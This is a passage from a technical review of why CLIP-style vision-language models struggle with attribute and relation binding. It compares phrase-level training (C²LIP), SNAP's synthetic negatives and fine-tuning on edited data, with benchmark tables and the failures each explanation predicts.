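| Small transformer, MS-COCO | 62.8% | 50.3% | 24.0% | 15.1% |
| Small transformer, TROHN-Img | 74.1% | 70.7% | 39.0% | 13.2% |

Fine-tuning helped on BiVLC, whose photographs come from MS-COCO, but barely helped on the rendered scenes. NegCLIP and TripletCLIP did no better on those scenes, scoring 1.8% and 1.2%. The transformer transferred better, but its score of 15.1% is still below chance and comes largely from colour. A version given only CLIP's two final vectors scored 1.2%, so the gain came from the patches and tokens, not the extra parameters. Like Kang and colleagues' network, the transformer has to process each image and caption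 together, so it can't search quickly through stored vectors as CLIP can.

### Short phrases in place of false captions

*No Hard Negatives Required* keeps the single score and changes what it has to match. A bag of words is usually enough to match a long caption, but the phrase "a red couch" is harder, because several images in a batch may contain a couch and something red. A standard language tool extracts such phrases from ordinary captions, and the model learns to match each image with its own phrases:

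$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(\kappa\,v_i\cdot c_j+b)\big)$$

Here $c_j$ is the vector of phrase $j$, $K$ is the number of phrases in the batch, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if phrase $j$ belongs to image $i$ and −1 if not. The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and the model learns $\kappa$ and $b$. An additional loss uses each phrase to select the relevant patches before the encoder merges them into one vector.

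The resulting model, C²LIP, started from SigLIP and trained for five passes over CC3M on eight graphics processors. It adds no parameters and is as fast to use as SigLIP. The control is SigLIP with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ replaced | SugarCrepe++ swapped | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 79.5% | 73.8% | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% | 73.5% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
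| C²LIP | 85.6% | 79.7% | 55.2% | 73.5% |

The phrase loss alone raised the SugarCrepe score to 85.3%, and selecting patches added only 0.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the training task, while the model still produced a single similarity score. The gain was also uneven. On SugarCrepe++, C²LIP beat the control by 9 points on swapped attributes but by only 1.6 on swapped objects, where it scored 44.1%. Neither benchmark requires the model to choose between images. The paper calls the final merging step "suboptimal".

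### SNAP: wrong answers made from existing vectors

SNAP, the method that Giakoumoglou and colleagues propose, needs neither an image generator nor a language model. For each image, it takes the 256 most similar wrong captions in the batch and makes new wrong answers from their vectors, either by mixing two of them or by adding a little random noise to one:

$$\tilde t=\gamma\,t_j+(1-\gamma)\,t_l\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde t=t_j+\text{noise}$$

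with $\gamma$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. It does the same with image vectors for each caption. The correct caption never enters the mixture, since the result would be partly right while the loss treated it as wrong.

With the mid-sized ViT-B/16, SNAP lengthened each pass over CC3M from 32.5 to 35.5 minutes, or about 9%, while generating TripletCLIP's data took days on dozens of processors. SNAP's gains are also small. When the same model was trained from scratch on CC12M, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 34.6% to 35.3%, and its R@1 for text retrieval on Flickr30k rose from 53.6% to 55.1%. Neither benchmark tests binding. A mixture of two captions about other pictures does not correspond to any particular change in the scene, so there is little reason to expect SNAP to teach the difference between a red cube and a blue one.

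Giakoumoglou and colleagues warn that outside generators can bring in knowledge that overlaps with the tests, though they do not measure how often this happens. A model trained on generated data might then improve because the generator had already learned about the test material, rather than because the model learned a distinction from the edited pairs. COCO-Counterfactuals and TripletCLIP both lack a control trained on generated images without paired changes, which would help separate the two effects. The warning also applies to C²LIP, whose training captions came from multimodal language models, but its control used the same captions.

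### Which failures each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should remain difficult after training:

| Explanation | What should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Training rarely rewards the distinction | Any change that ordinary batches seldom test | Edited pairs or short phrases, with one score |
| The encoders store binding in different directions | Swapped attributes, when matching images with captions | A matrix between the encoders |
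| The encoders do not store the distinction | The same change, even within one encoder | Retraining the encoders or using patch positions |
| One vector cannot hold it | Swaps, positions and negation, whatever the data | Comparing regions with phrases |

Edited and generated data have worked well on the changes covered by the first explanation, that the limit lies in the data. Single-vector CLIP improved on objects, attributes and especially counts after training on VisMin. Training on TROHN-Img raised CLIP's BiVLC score on replaced content by 19 points, though ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 13 of them. Training that checked the parts of a caption also reduced half-truth errors, in which correct details outweigh a wrong one.

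Colour swaps fit the second explanation best, because a matrix was enough to correct them in simple scenes. Left-right relations fit the third, because Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that most CLIP image vectors contain almost no information about which object was on which side, so a matrix would have little to recover. Separate crops also lose their position in the image, whereas Kang and colleagues' map keeps the position of every patch.

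The fourth explanation is too strong as a claim about all possible training, but it describes many current models well. Fine-tuning Perception Encoder, a newer model of CLIP's type, on TROHN-Img raised its score on BiVLC's swaps from 13.4% to 43.7%, slightly above the small transformer's 42.9%. But on the rendered scenes, the fine-tuned model scored 9.8%, while the transformer scored 24.0%.
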